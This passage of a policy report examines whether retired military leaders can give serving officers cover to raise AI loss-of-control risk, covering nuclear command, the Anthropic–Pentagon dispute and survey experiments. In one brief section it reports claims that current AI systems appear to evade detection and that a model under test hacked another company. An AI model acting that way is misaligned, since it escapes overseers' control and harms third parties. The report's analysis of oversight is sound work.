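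Danzig also described a case in which a scientist helped persuade military officers. As Under Secretary of the Navy in the 1990s, he wanted the Joint Staff to take biological warfare more seriously and to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some of its members preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. Danzig had the support of Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and university president, who could tell them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Danzig says the push succeeded. This is one anecdote from the man who won the argument, and Lederberg had a senior official on his side, but it counts against the idea that officers will not listen to professors.

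### Dees and Work on falling behind

Dees, a retired major general who served for 31 years, wrote about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human oversight. The Pentagon insisted that it be able to use AI for every lawful purpose. When they could not agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of military work.

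Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, took the dispute as proof that the United States does not control the AI its forces depend on. The Pentagon buys access to models that private companies train, test and update, so a few firms that are not accountable to voters have an effective veto over how the country fights. A company can change its policy or cut off access during a crisis. Meanwhile, China and its partners can adapt openly available models such as DeepSeek to their forces' needs. If this continues, he argued, the United States could face a serious military disadvantage.

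He wants Washington to invest in high-performing open-source models that the government and its closest allies can inspect, change and use without a company's permission. The government could develop them itself or work with trusted research institutions. He accepts that military AI needs limits and that people can reasonably disagree about autonomy, targeting and surveillance, but he wants elected officials and military leaders to set those limits, not companies through their terms of use.

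Much of this is persuasive. A commander who relies on a system needs to know it will still work next week. Dees supports the point by noting that America builds its own ships and designs its own weapons. Private contractors do most of that work, but the Navy owns a ship once the shipyard delivers it, while a company that rents out a model keeps control of it.

He does not address a difficulty with his remedy. He is alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos model can reportedly find unknown software weaknesses and turn them into weapons, and he warns that criminals would exploit it if it lacked guardrails. But once a developer publishes a model openly, anyone can copy it and usually strip out its safeguards. The government could avoid this problem by keeping its models secret, but then they would not be open-source in the usual sense.

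Dees also uses "control" differently from Browne. Dees is asking whether the government or a company gives the orders, while Browne is asking whether the machine will obey anyone. Outright Pentagon ownership of a superintelligence would meet Dees's demand without easing Browne's fear.

Dees does not discuss extinction or a ban on superintelligence. His reasoning would count strongly against a halt by America alone, because China would carry on. It applies much less to the ban Browne proposes, which would also require China to stop. A supporter of that ban could share Dees's fear of falling behind and argue that an agreement, if it could be verified, is the surest way to prevent that.

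Robert Work helped turn the fear of falling behind into defense strategy. He was Deputy Secretary of Defense, one step below the posts that qualify someone as a retired leader in this report. According to CNAS, a report on war in the robotic age that he co-wrote before taking office became the intellectual basis for the "third offset strategy" he then promoted in the Pentagon. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's other advantages, such as larger forces.

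Work also addressed loss of control. In CNAS (2021) he proposed seven principles for weapons with autonomous functions, intended to preserve human judgement over the use of force and make such weapons less likely to escape control or attack the wrong target. A leading advocate of robotic warfare thus treated loss of control as a normal engineering and command problem. A serving officer who wants to raise the issue can cite his example, though Work was writing about individual weapons, not a system more intelligent than its makers.

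### Shanahan on nuclear command

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was the first director of both Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known early AI programme, and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He retired in 2020 after 36 years in the Air Force. While he still ran the centre, he said at a conference that nobody was a stronger proponent of AI in the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause". He was referring to nuclear command and control, the Arms Control Association reported.

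Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more concerned about the information that reaches the human who decides whether to launch nuclear weapons than about a machine with the authority to launch them. He welcomed the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but he thinks that everyone already understands the danger of giving a machine that authority, and that governments can forbid it fairly easily.

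That decision comes at the end of a long process involving satellites, sensors, intelligence analysts and military planners. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military systems feed information into them. AI could enter at any of these points without the president's knowledge. For example, an image-recognition program might mislabel lorries as missile launchers. A language model might then include the finding in a summary, and a tired staff officer might trust it because it is clear and well written. By the time someone briefs the president, several sources would seem to agree, but they would all depend on the first mistake.

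Shanahan is also worried about AI agents, systems that act on their own across software and networks. He thinks they pose "enormous risks to nuclear operations", partly because it is much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task. His concern comes close to what AI researchers call loss of control, though he confines it to the military's own systems.

He also warns of a danger that could arise even if AI works as designed. Countries hide missile submarines at sea so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. If an enemy's AI could reliably find those submarines, a country might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis.

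These dangers are worse when a country plans to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, because it may have only minutes to decide. In his 2025 interview, Danzig described a president who has about thirty minutes to make such a decision and sees no missile himself. Satellites detect the launch, computer models interpret the data, and the president is unlikely to understand either. Danzig concluded that, even now, people exaggerate how much of the decision is human.

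At least one country may already have gone further. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders appear to be dead or incapacitated. Work said he believed Russia still operates it, according to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reposted article that gives little support for the claim. Perimeter predates modern AI, but it suggests a government's promise to keep humans in control may have exceptions.

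Shanahan wants the leaders of nuclear-armed states to publicly affirm that humans will control every aspect of nuclear use. He also wants senior military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies of where AI affects nuclear decisions, including its effects through conventional weapons and intelligence systems. He would require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it. If a study shows that the combined effects are too dangerous, he would accept an outright prohibition on that use. But he says "the goal is not to halt AI adoption", and he expects AI to be valuable in areas such as weapon safety.

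The lieutenant colonel with the unwritten slide could propose the disclosure rule at her next briefing without mentioning extinction. Her general might be able to order it, and she could cite a retired officer who ran the Pentagon's AI centre.

Shanahan's proposals are more developed than the evidence for his warning. He gives no case in which AI distorted a nuclear assessment, and he says there is no sign that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. He also says that no existing simulation can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis, so a study could find some errors but could not show that none remained. The danger is large enough that a study may still be justified, which is roughly his position.

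Public statements like his seem to be rare from former commanders of nuclear forces, or from defence ministers other than Browne. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework for EDTs in NC3* (2024) makes a related proposal, that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty jointly recognise the risks that several new technologies together create for nuclear command. The Network's members include former defence ministers, but this is a think-tank report and not an appeal in their names.

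In his argument, Shanahan quoted Danzig's prediction that new technologies would produce accidents and sabotage. A retired general thus cited a former service secretary as an authority on losing control of technology, much as the theory of cover would suggest. But Shanahan no longer had a career to protect, and he was writing about accidents in military systems, a more respectable subject than extinction.

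### Doubts about extinction

No retired leader seems to have rejected the risk of extinction outright and given reasons. Shanahan has come closest, in a comment on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Shanahan wrote that he was sceptical that the current course of AI development would lead to extinction, but that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. A reader quoted his comment beneath Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

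He did not explain his doubt. He is a general who takes the book seriously but does not believe its thesis, so both supporters and opponents of a halt can accurately cite him. His nuclear warning also overlaps with catastrophic AI risk more than his scepticism suggests, because a nuclear war caused by an AI error would cause mass death even if some of humanity survived.

Shanahan usually avoids science-fiction portrayals of AI. Before a public talk in October 2025, he described the reality of AI as "far less cinematic and far more useful", according to Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters*. Hearing this probably makes it easier for officers to talk about AI in general, but may make it harder for them to talk about scenarios that do resemble science fiction.

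### The letter about Anthropic

The dispute that troubled Dees has drawn many more retired leaders into public argument than the danger of superintelligence has. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a letter that 35 people sent to the heads of the congressional armed services committees on 5 March 2026, objecting to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Eleven of the signatories were retired leaders. Eight of these were flag officers, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden and Admiral William Owens, and three were former service secretaries, Danzig, Carlos Del Toro and F. Whitten Peters. The other signatories included law professors, technology executives, campaigners and the president of a teachers' union.

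They argued that Congress had created the power to designate a supply chain risk in order to keep out foreign adversaries, and that the Pentagon was using it to punish an American company for a disagreement. They wrote that the threat raised serious concerns about free speech and would frighten other firms away from government work. They defended Anthropic's two limits as mainstream positions, consistent with the laws of war and the Constitution. They also asked Congress to write rules for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and to make sure nobody could use the designation this way again.

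The signatories did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of human control. They wrote that America "is in an AI race it cannot afford to lose" and objected to the designation partly because it would weaken the country in that race. The letter is not evidence that retired officers fear catastrophic AI. On the central question of who should decide how the military uses AI, the signatories are fairly close to Dees, who was more critical of Anthropic. Both want accountable public officials to decide, although Dees would give military leaders a share in the decision and the signatories wanted Congress to make it.

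Gizmodo's headline, *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*, listed the former military officials first, although fewer than a third of the signatories were retired leaders. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence had used Mullen's name in a similar way. Campaigners and editors evidently think such names impress readers.

Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, had also asked a federal court to block the designation. Several former national security officials supported Anthropic on appeal. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) summarises their argument that the designation was pretextual retaliation that violated the relevant statutes and the Constitution.

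Hayden and other retired leaders had also defended Senator Kelly's right to speak. Both disputes concerned what the executive branch may do to someone who defies it, a subject on which a former service secretary can speak from experience. Both also involved a court case, a deadline and lawyers ready to collect signatures. The director of Protect Democracy, which filed the retired officers' brief for Kelly, signed the Anthropic letter. A warning about superintelligence has few of these features, so the small number of retired leaders known to have signed one may partly reflect who asked them, as well as what they believe.

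Congress heard about autonomous weapons again that summer, but not from the retired officers. In June, Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026) asked the armed services committees to use the annual defence bill to require human control over lethal decisions. The three men run advocacy groups on AI policy. Two once worked at the Pentagon, but none held a post that would make him a retired leader.

### Paid positions

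General Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency until February 2024. Four months later he joined the board and the safety and security committee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Keith Alexander, another former head of the agency, became a director of Amazon in 2020, and Amazon has since invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Work joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon in 2017, soon after he left the Pentagon. Shanahan works as a consultant and as a fellow at organisations such as CNAS.

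A sceptical officer could reasonably discount what such people say about AI, but not all of it equally. If a director of an AI company tells the public that its systems are under control, he is saying what the company wants people to believe, so listeners should want other evidence. If he warns that those systems could kill people, he risks his position and perhaps the value of his shares, so the warning deserves more credit.

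This rule has exceptions, so a better test is whether the speaker's employer would gain if people believed the speaker. A company can benefit from a frightening description of its own product, because it makes the product sound powerful, and from warnings that lead to regulation its smaller rivals cannot afford. When a director of an arms manufacturer warns that America is falling behind, his company would sell more if the government acted on the warning.

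Money can also support warnings about loss of control. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, gave CNAS a grant in 2017 that allowed Danzig to write *Technology Roulette*. It then gave another $400,352 so that he could take the ideas to American officials and to national security leaders abroad. Browne advises the campaign group ControlAI. Part of the effort to put retired leaders in front of officials therefore came from people who already worried about the risk. This doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. But an officer who trusts Nakasone less because of his ties to OpenAI should also trust these warnings somewhat less.

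One argument for industry posts is that they give retired leaders knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. Danzig complained in 2025 that the government had far too little real AI expertise at senior levels and was too distant from the companies, and he wanted more people to move between the two. Someone on OpenAI's safety committee can question its engineers and may learn about failures before the public does. There is no public evidence that Mullen has had comparable access.

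But a director owes his company loyalty and usually has to keep its secrets. He may learn something alarming and be unable to repeat it, much as a former intelligence chief cannot repeat what he read in office. If he stays on the board and says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether he has seen the evidence and found it reassuring.

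## Why a retired admiral might reassure officers when a professor does not

Retired leaders might still help the lieutenant colonel with her slide, whatever their paid ties, because a respected name could change her general's reaction even if he learns nothing new about AI.

### The argument in five steps

1. Officers judge a subject partly by who raises it.
2. A retired commander shares their training and loyalties, and a professor usually does not.
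3. The commander has a reputation among officers and could lose it by saying something foolish, so they assume he has thought about the matter.
4. An officer who cites him therefore runs less risk of ridicule than one who cites a professor.
5. Because the risk is lower, more officers raise the subject.

All five steps are factual claims that researchers could test. They could show officers the same text under different names, or ask whether officers regard a retired admiral as one of their own and would think less of him for a silly warning. Whether citing him is safer depends on how superiors react, so someone has to ask the superiors, even though the claim looks like a conclusion from the earlier steps. To test whether more officers then speak, researchers could count them. None of the steps requires AI to be dangerous, so the argument would work equally well for an admiral who was wrong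 about the risk.

Some evidence on shared loyalty comes from outside the military. The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey showed Australians an interview in which the speaker called them racist and uncultured. Only 5% of readers strongly disagreed when he attributed the remarks to an Australian, but half did when the critic was English, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004). Criticism from foreigners who had lived in Australia for years was received no better than criticism from those who had never visited. Hornsey's explanation was that people trust an insider's motives. If officers react the same way, a professor cannot overcome their distrust by learning more about the armed forces. But Thürmer and McCrea warn in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021) that most of the classic studies of this effect had too few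 participants to measure it reliably.

A later Dutch experiment found the same preference for insiders. In *Rules of engagement*, Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) told 808 ethnic Dutch people about a man who had put up a poster blaming either the Dutch or refugees for the country's troubles over refugees. Participants agreed more, by about a third of a standard deviation, when the man seemed to be criticising his own group. But they judged a Dutchman who blamed refugees less favourably, even though he belonged to their own group.

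This complicates the argument, because a retired admiral who warns about superintelligence is mostly criticising AI companies, and he isn't one of their engineers. He would have the insider's advantage if he told officers that the military was neglecting a danger, as a computer scientist would if she said that her own field was building something dangerous.

The claim about reputation fits Mullen fairly well. Many of today's generals were mid-career officers when he was chairman, and some will remember working for him. But a reputation guarantees that someone was careful only if he could lose it by being careless. Mullen risked much less by signing than a serving officer would, because nobody can now deny him a promotion and he gave no reasons that anyone could criticize.

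### Whether officers distrust professors

The argument also assumes that a professor's name offers an officer little protection. Military writers have argued for years about whether their profession looks down on scholarship. A teacher of officers complained in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that too many senior leaders joke to his students about how little of the reading they did at staff college. The Army War College's *Whiskey over Books, Again?* (2016) revisits an older worry that the officer corps was splitting into thinkers and "doers". David Gurney, then editor of the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, dismissed such claims as a "threadbare stereotype" in a reply in Small Wars Journal. These are the opinions of people with long experience, and none of them measured how officers regard scholarship.

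Since February 2026, a professor's name may also carry a political risk. Hegseth ended graduate-level military education programmes and fellowships at Harvard for active-duty officers, and claimed that most Ivy League universities have a "pervasive bias", according to *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). WYSU (2026) reported him saying that too many officers had come back from Harvard with "heads full of globalist and radical ideologies". Ma's *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (2026) reports that he extended the ban three weeks later to other leading universities, some of which work with the Pentagon on AI.

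Hegseth restricted where officers may study, but they can still quote a scientist from Toronto or Montreal in a slide. Even so, an ambitious officer might decide that this is a bad year to rely on professors from a famous university to support her argument. It is less clear that such caution reflects any lasting distrust of professors, given Danzig's story of the Nobel laureate and the anthrax vaccine.

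### How much an endorsement has to change

An endorsement might make ridicule less likely and still not persuade the lieutenant colonel to speak. Suppose, for illustration, that she values raising the matter at 2 and ridicule at minus 10. If *p* is the chance of ridicule, she can expect 2 − 10*p* from speaking and zero from staying silent, so she speaks only if *p* is below 20%.

| Chance of ridicule | Expected value of speaking | What she does |
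|---|---|---|
| 30%, with no endorsement | −1 | Stays silent |
| 25%, with a weak endorsement | −0.5 | Stays silent |
| 15%, with a strong endorsement | +0.5 | Adds the slide |

The weak endorsement halves her expected loss, and she could truthfully say on a survey that the admiral's signature had made her more comfortable. But she still wouldn't show her general the slide. A colleague who plans to leave the service next year might count ridicule as a loss of only 5. He would speak at any chance of ridicule below 40%, so he doesn't need the admiral's endorsement. An endorsement changes the behaviour only of officers whose limit on acceptable risk lies between the old risk and the new one, and nobody knows how many there are.

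Her decision depends on her own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. *The Spiral of Silence, Employee Silence, and Courageous Followership* (Noble, 2025) applies to the military an older idea that people avoid a topic when they believe others disagree with them.

For the same reason, the lieutenant colonel has to believe that her general respects the endorsement, and her own admiration for the admiral isn't enough. Suppose she thinks the chance of ridicule is 10% if the general knows of the endorsement and respects it, and 30% otherwise. The overall chance is below 20% only if she thinks it more likely than not that he does both. If she gives an 80% chance that he has heard of it, and a 60% chance that he would respect it if he had, the chance of both is 48%. The risk of ridicule is then 20.4%, so she stays silent.

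She could make sure he knows by putting Mullen's name on the slide. But he might then wonder what she had been reading. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) models this problem. A person speaks if the benefit exceeds the social penalty, which is γ(E[*t* | speaks] − *t̄*). Here *t* is how strongly she leans towards the unpopular view for reasons of her own, *t̄* is the average person's leaning, and γ is how much the audience's opinion of her matters. The penalty is large if her audience concludes from her words that she is an unusual sort of person. A well-known outside reason reduces it by giving them another explanation. The general might otherwise attribute the slide to her own unusual leanings, but if Mullen's signature could have persuaded any sensible officer, he can infer much less about her from it.

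The economists tested this by having American liberals read a newspaper article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. The participants could then post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police. The tweet implied that they had read the article either before or after joining the campaign. They were 11 percentage points more willing to post when it implied that the article had come first. Other people who saw that version were also 7 points less likely, from a base of 47%, to deny its author a $1 bonus. For causes that carried less stigma, the order made no difference to willingness to post. So an admiral's name should help an officer speak up only if fear of ridicule is keeping her quiet. The researchers never posted the tweets, according to CEPR's *Rationales and social cover*, so nobody's career was at stake.

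In this experiment, a professor protected the speaker from social penalties among liberals, who may well respect Princeton more than Hegseth does. Still, the result shows that academics can provide this protection in front of some audiences.

A companion experiment suggests that the general may not have to respect the admiral. Conservatives were 17 points more willing to post a tweet in favour of deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico when it implied that they had seen a clip of the Fox News host Tucker Carlson first. Most of the stigma attached to that view comes from liberals, few of whom admire Carlson, yet the clip reduced the penalty by 7 points. So the general may only need to accept that the admiral could have persuaded a reasonable officer, even if the admiral didn't persuade him.

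A retired admiral's views on AI risk can reassure an officer only if the officer's superior knows about them. In the experiment in *Disguising Prejudice*, people were much more willing to donate to an anti-immigrant organisation when others would be able to see that they had first read a study on immigrants and crime. Bursztyn and colleagues add that an obscure source can backfire, because only people who already hold the view tend to read it. A general who saw Mullen's name in the newspaper won't assume that a lieutenant colonel who mentions him has been reading a campaign group's website.

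### An admiral who repeats the academics

A retired admiral usually has no technical knowledge of AI. If he is repeating what Hinton and Bengio say, an officer could cite them directly. Ten admirals who rely on the same two scientists add almost nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous.

His defenders can concede this and still think his name is useful. Commanders constantly act on advice from engineers, doctors and intelligence analysts whose work they cannot check, and much of their skill lies in deciding which specialists to believe. When a retired commander endorses a warning, officers learn that someone trained to make that kind of decision heard the scientists and did not find them ridiculous. Browne does this openly, but the defence works less well for Mullen, who signed without explaining why.

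Retired leaders who work through the question themselves may also disagree with the scientists, as Danzig did when he doubted that AGI would arrive at any single moment. An officer looking for a retired leader who thought independently and still agreed with the scientists will find few.

The line between experts and everyone else is also less sharp than the objection implies. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the 111 didn't know specific concepts from AI safety research, so some of them presumably take the danger partly on their colleagues' word, as an admiral does.

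### One name among celebrities

Mullen signed alongside actors, religious leaders and Prince Harry. Harrison Dupré, in *Steves Unite*, called the religious, media and technology figures on the list a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array". An officer who sees Mullen's name there may conclude that he signed as a celebrity and was not giving a military judgement.

The organisers wanted a mixed list of signatories, and such a list helps an officer who has to stay out of party politics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with public figures from the left and the right. If an officer cites a list that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, her general will find it hard to accuse her of taking a side. She can also name Mullen on her slide without naming the actors who signed.

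But she needs to know that the concern is respectable among soldiers, and a wide range of signatories shows only that it is common. A shorter letter signed only by retired officers would better show that it is respectable, even if it got less public attention.

### The chain of command

Officers take their lead mainly from the people who can promote them, and in 2026 those people wanted AI adopted quickly. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth gave each military department and combatant command thirty days to name at least three projects that would follow the Pentagon's fastest AI programmes. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so the lieutenant colonel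 could read that sentence as the Secretary's answer to her slide. He also promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that in September the Pentagon rejected a former Anthropic researcher's extinction warning, which other AI researchers had backed. After that, an officer might reasonably put the chance of ridicule well above 30%, and a retired admiral would have to do a lot to reassure them.

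One decent reply is that military custom expects officers to advise frankly before a decision and defer afterwards, and a slide in an internal briefing is advice. Even strict defenders of civilian control accept such advice. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who objects when generals resign in protest because they then move from advising to making policy. Another reply is that Hegseth's threat concerned people who hold up AI projects. The officer presenting the slide would not be holding one up, though a nervous officer may not want to rely on that distinction.

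The other reply is that the message from superiors has been changing. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took them as signs of a more cautious approach, although both documents also claim to speed up AI adoption. A respected outsider may sway officers whose superiors send mixed signals, but probably can't if those superiors are plainly hostile.

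This objection also suggests an easier remedy than finding more admirals. *Psychological Safety in the Armed Forces* describes organisations in which people voice concerns without expecting humiliation or punishment. If the lieutenant colonel's general asked his staff for the strangest risk they could defend, he would do more than Mullen has to help her present her slide.

### Distance from present facts and secrets

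Retired leaders lose touch once they stop reading the daily intelligence, and an officer may suspect that a man who left in 2011 is describing the military as it was then. Adelman and Verkuyten cite earlier work in which insiders lost their advantage once the experimenters described them as only weakly connected to the group. If officers see retirement as a weak connection, they will treat a retired commander as an outsider.

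Most officers probably still see a retired admiral as one of their own. Retired admirals keep their titles, and government lawyers argued in the Kelly case that retired officers still belong to the armed forces. Retirement also gives them an advantage over serving leaders, because listeners know that a retired admiral isn't reading out his department's position.

Retired officers' loss of access to secrets may matter less on AI risk than on other military subjects. A retired admiral who comments on Chinese submarines without current intelligence is guessing. But private companies build the most advanced AI, and much of the argument about losing control of it is public, so a serving general may know no more about it than a retired one. Lost access matters more when the subject is how the Pentagon uses AI now. On that subject, Shanahan has a better claim to be heard than Mullen because he left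 more recently.

### Sounding like an opponent of military AI

Colleagues may think an officer who warns of catastrophe opposes the drones and software they are trying to buy. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, similarly called the October 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, as thezvi recounts, although the signatories asked only for a ban on superintelligence.

In his 2025 talk, Beall guarded against the confusion by also calling for the Department of Defense to become "twice as lethal at half the cost" and to get AI to its troops in days instead of months. A retired commander who favours military AI but fears superintelligence can be more convincing than a professor with the same views, because few people suspect an admiral of opposing weapons in general.

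Public opinion also gives some reason to doubt that seeing AI as dangerous conflicts with wanting the military to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a survey in nine countries, reports that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that frightened people may not want their own forces to go without AI, or that some respondents who rated the risks highly merely meant that AI is important. The survey covered the public, not officers, and it can't show that warning people about AI makes them support its military use. But if the first explanation is right, an admiral who convinces officers that superintelligence is dangerous might also convince some of them that America should build it first, which should worry anyone who wants a ban.

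### What the academics supply

Suppose the lieutenant colonel shows her slide, nobody laughs, and the general asks how a computer program would get out of anyone's control. She can't answer by pointing to Mullen's signature. She needs an explanation, which people who study AI can provide.

In September 2026 several of them made parts of this argument in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that companies cannot reliably control the systems they have today, and that future ones will be smarter and harder to understand. The article cites systems that already act on their own and appear to evade detection, and an OpenAI model under test that hacked another company, Hugging Face. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of losing control within a few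 decades "way above 50%" if an unrestricted race produced billions of superintelligent robots. His figure is a personal judgement and depends on that condition, but the general can look for flaws in the reasoning behind it and ask what would lower it.

The organisers of the October 2025 statement, which Mullen endorsed, also left the explaining to a scientist. In the announcement, Hardin quoted Bengio on the need to work out scientifically how to design systems that cannot harm people.

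Academics can make the stronger claim that good reasons eventually make a subject respectable without help from famous soldiers. Officers are used to technical arguments, and many have advanced degrees. A civilian scholar who spent a year at the Army War College argued in War Room, the college's online journal, that the college should hire more civilian scholars because outsiders are more likely to question what the military takes for granted. A professor who teaches colonels every week may also be safer for them to cite than someone they know only from television.

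News coverage may also make admirals less necessary. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) told readers of Defense One, a defence trade publication, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An officer can put a trade-press headline on a slide without explaining where she found it.

### Where evidence could decide

Both sides can accept that scientists supply the reasons and that fear of ridicule silences some officers. They disagree about the following points.

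- Does the name matter when the reasons are the same? Researchers could give serving officers one paragraph on loss of control, signed by a retired admiral or by a computer scientist, and ask whether they would use it in a briefing. If cover works as its defenders think, more officers will use the admiral's version, even if both versions leave them equally worried about AI.
- Do superiors think better of an officer who cites an admiral? Colonels and generals could rate the judgement of a briefer who cites one or the other. If the ratings don't differ, the admiral offers no extra protection, whatever junior officers believe.
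- Does the admiral's advantage survive a hard question? The same superiors could watch the briefer answer a question about mechanism, with and without a scientist's explanation to draw on. Academics should expect the explanation to matter more than the signature by the end.
- Can a retired name outweigh the current leadership? Some participants could first read a statement in which the Secretary dismisses the danger. If the admiral's effect then disappears, he helps only when the chain of command is silent or divided.
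- How much do retirement and company cost him? Researchers could vary whether the admiral left two years ago or fifteen, and whether he signed with other officers or with actors.
- Do officers who feel safer actually speak? Someone would have to count briefings, journal articles and exercises on loss of control before and after a prominent endorsement, and separate its effect from that of AI incidents in the same months. If officers report more comfort but the count doesn't move, the endorsement was too weak to get them past their limit.

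## Experiments and surveys on whose word counts with military audiences

Political scientists have tested the influence of American generals in survey experiments since at least 2012. They tell some participants, chosen at random, what the military thinks of a candidate or a war, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' answers. Most participants have been civilians, and the questions have been about elections and wars. The lieutenant colonel can't learn from these studies how her general would react to Mullen's name, but she can get some idea of how much a commander's statement can change people's opinions and when it stops having an effect.

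### Endorsing a president

*Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2012) surveyed 2,517 registered voters during the 2012 presidential race. The researchers asked one third only whom they would vote for. They first told another third that "most members of the military and veterans" supported Barack Obama, and told the rest the same about Mitt Romney.

The endorsements had almost no effect overall. Obama had 45% among voters who heard of no endorsement, 48% among those who heard that the military backed him, and 48% among those who heard that it backed Romney. Romney's share never changed by more than a point. None of these differences was statistically significant.

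Independents seemed to respond more. Their support for Obama rose from 32% to 41% when they heard that the military preferred him, and support among those who did not follow foreign policy closely rose by 14 points. But when the researchers included independents who leaned towards one candidate, the increase shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant. The endorsement probably worked only on people who had not made up their minds. Generals who have never thought about losing control of AI are in a similar position, though they have formed opinions over their careers about which warnings to take seriously.

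Golby and Feaver repeated the experiment in October 2020, which helps because anyone who divides a sample into enough small groups will find an effect in one of them by chance. They compared a control group of about 850 people with four other groups of similar size. One group read that most members of the military supported Joe Biden, and another read that most supported Donald Trump. The remaining two read the same claims about "most retired admirals and generals". Golby and Feaver reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that once again most voters did not move, while independents moved nearly 10 points towards the Democrat. The effect was about the same whether the endorsement came from retired officers or from the military as a whole.

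They think independents responded to the Democratic endorsements because they were surprising. Voters expect officers to prefer Republicans, so they learn little when officers endorse one. By that reasoning, people should pay more attention to an admiral who wants to stop a powerful technology than to one who wants to buy it.

### Opposing a war

The same researchers found clearer effects when they asked about military force. *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) used a YouGov online survey of 5,500 Americans from the summer of 2012. The questions covered real and hypothetical uses of force (Brookings, *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*). Some participants heard that military leaders favoured the action, some that they opposed it, and some heard nothing about the military's view. Military opposition lowered public support by 7 percentage points, while approval raised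 it by only 3, according to CNAS (2013). Republicans were the most responsive to military leaders' views.

Opposition again had the larger effect in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018), which drew on nearly 12,000 interviews. The researchers also estimated that military opinion worked mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they thought it would succeed. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the generals' opinion but not people's beliefs about legitimacy.

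Both findings are mildly encouraging for someone who wants retired leaders to warn about AI. In the 2013 study, opposition moved people more than twice as far as approval did, and a call to halt superintelligence is a form of opposition. If the admiral mainly affects what people consider legitimate, he also doesn't have to teach anyone how AI works. But a mission is legitimate when people think the country may properly carry it out, and the lieutenant colonel needs her general to think that a subject is fit for a briefing. People may grant a commander authority over whether a mission is legitimate but not over which subjects are fit for a briefing.

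Michael Robinson tested retired commanders separately in an experiment for *Danger Close*, his doctoral dissertation at Stanford (Robinson 2018). In December 2016, 1,000 people read short news stories. In one story the president proposed sending forces to a small former Soviet state under threat from Russia. In another he proposed intervening in a country where an authoritarian regime was clashing with protesters. The military's response varied between silence, support and opposition. The opposition was a statement by a serving commander, a leaked memorandum from a regional headquarters, or comments by a retired commander on cable news.

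| What the military did | Change in public support for the intervention |
|---|---|
| Supported it | +2 points |
| Opposed it, all three forms together | −8 points |
| Opposed it in a serving commander's statement | about −5 points |
| Opposed it in a leaked memorandum | nearly −10 points |
| Opposed it through a retired commander on television | nearly −11 points |

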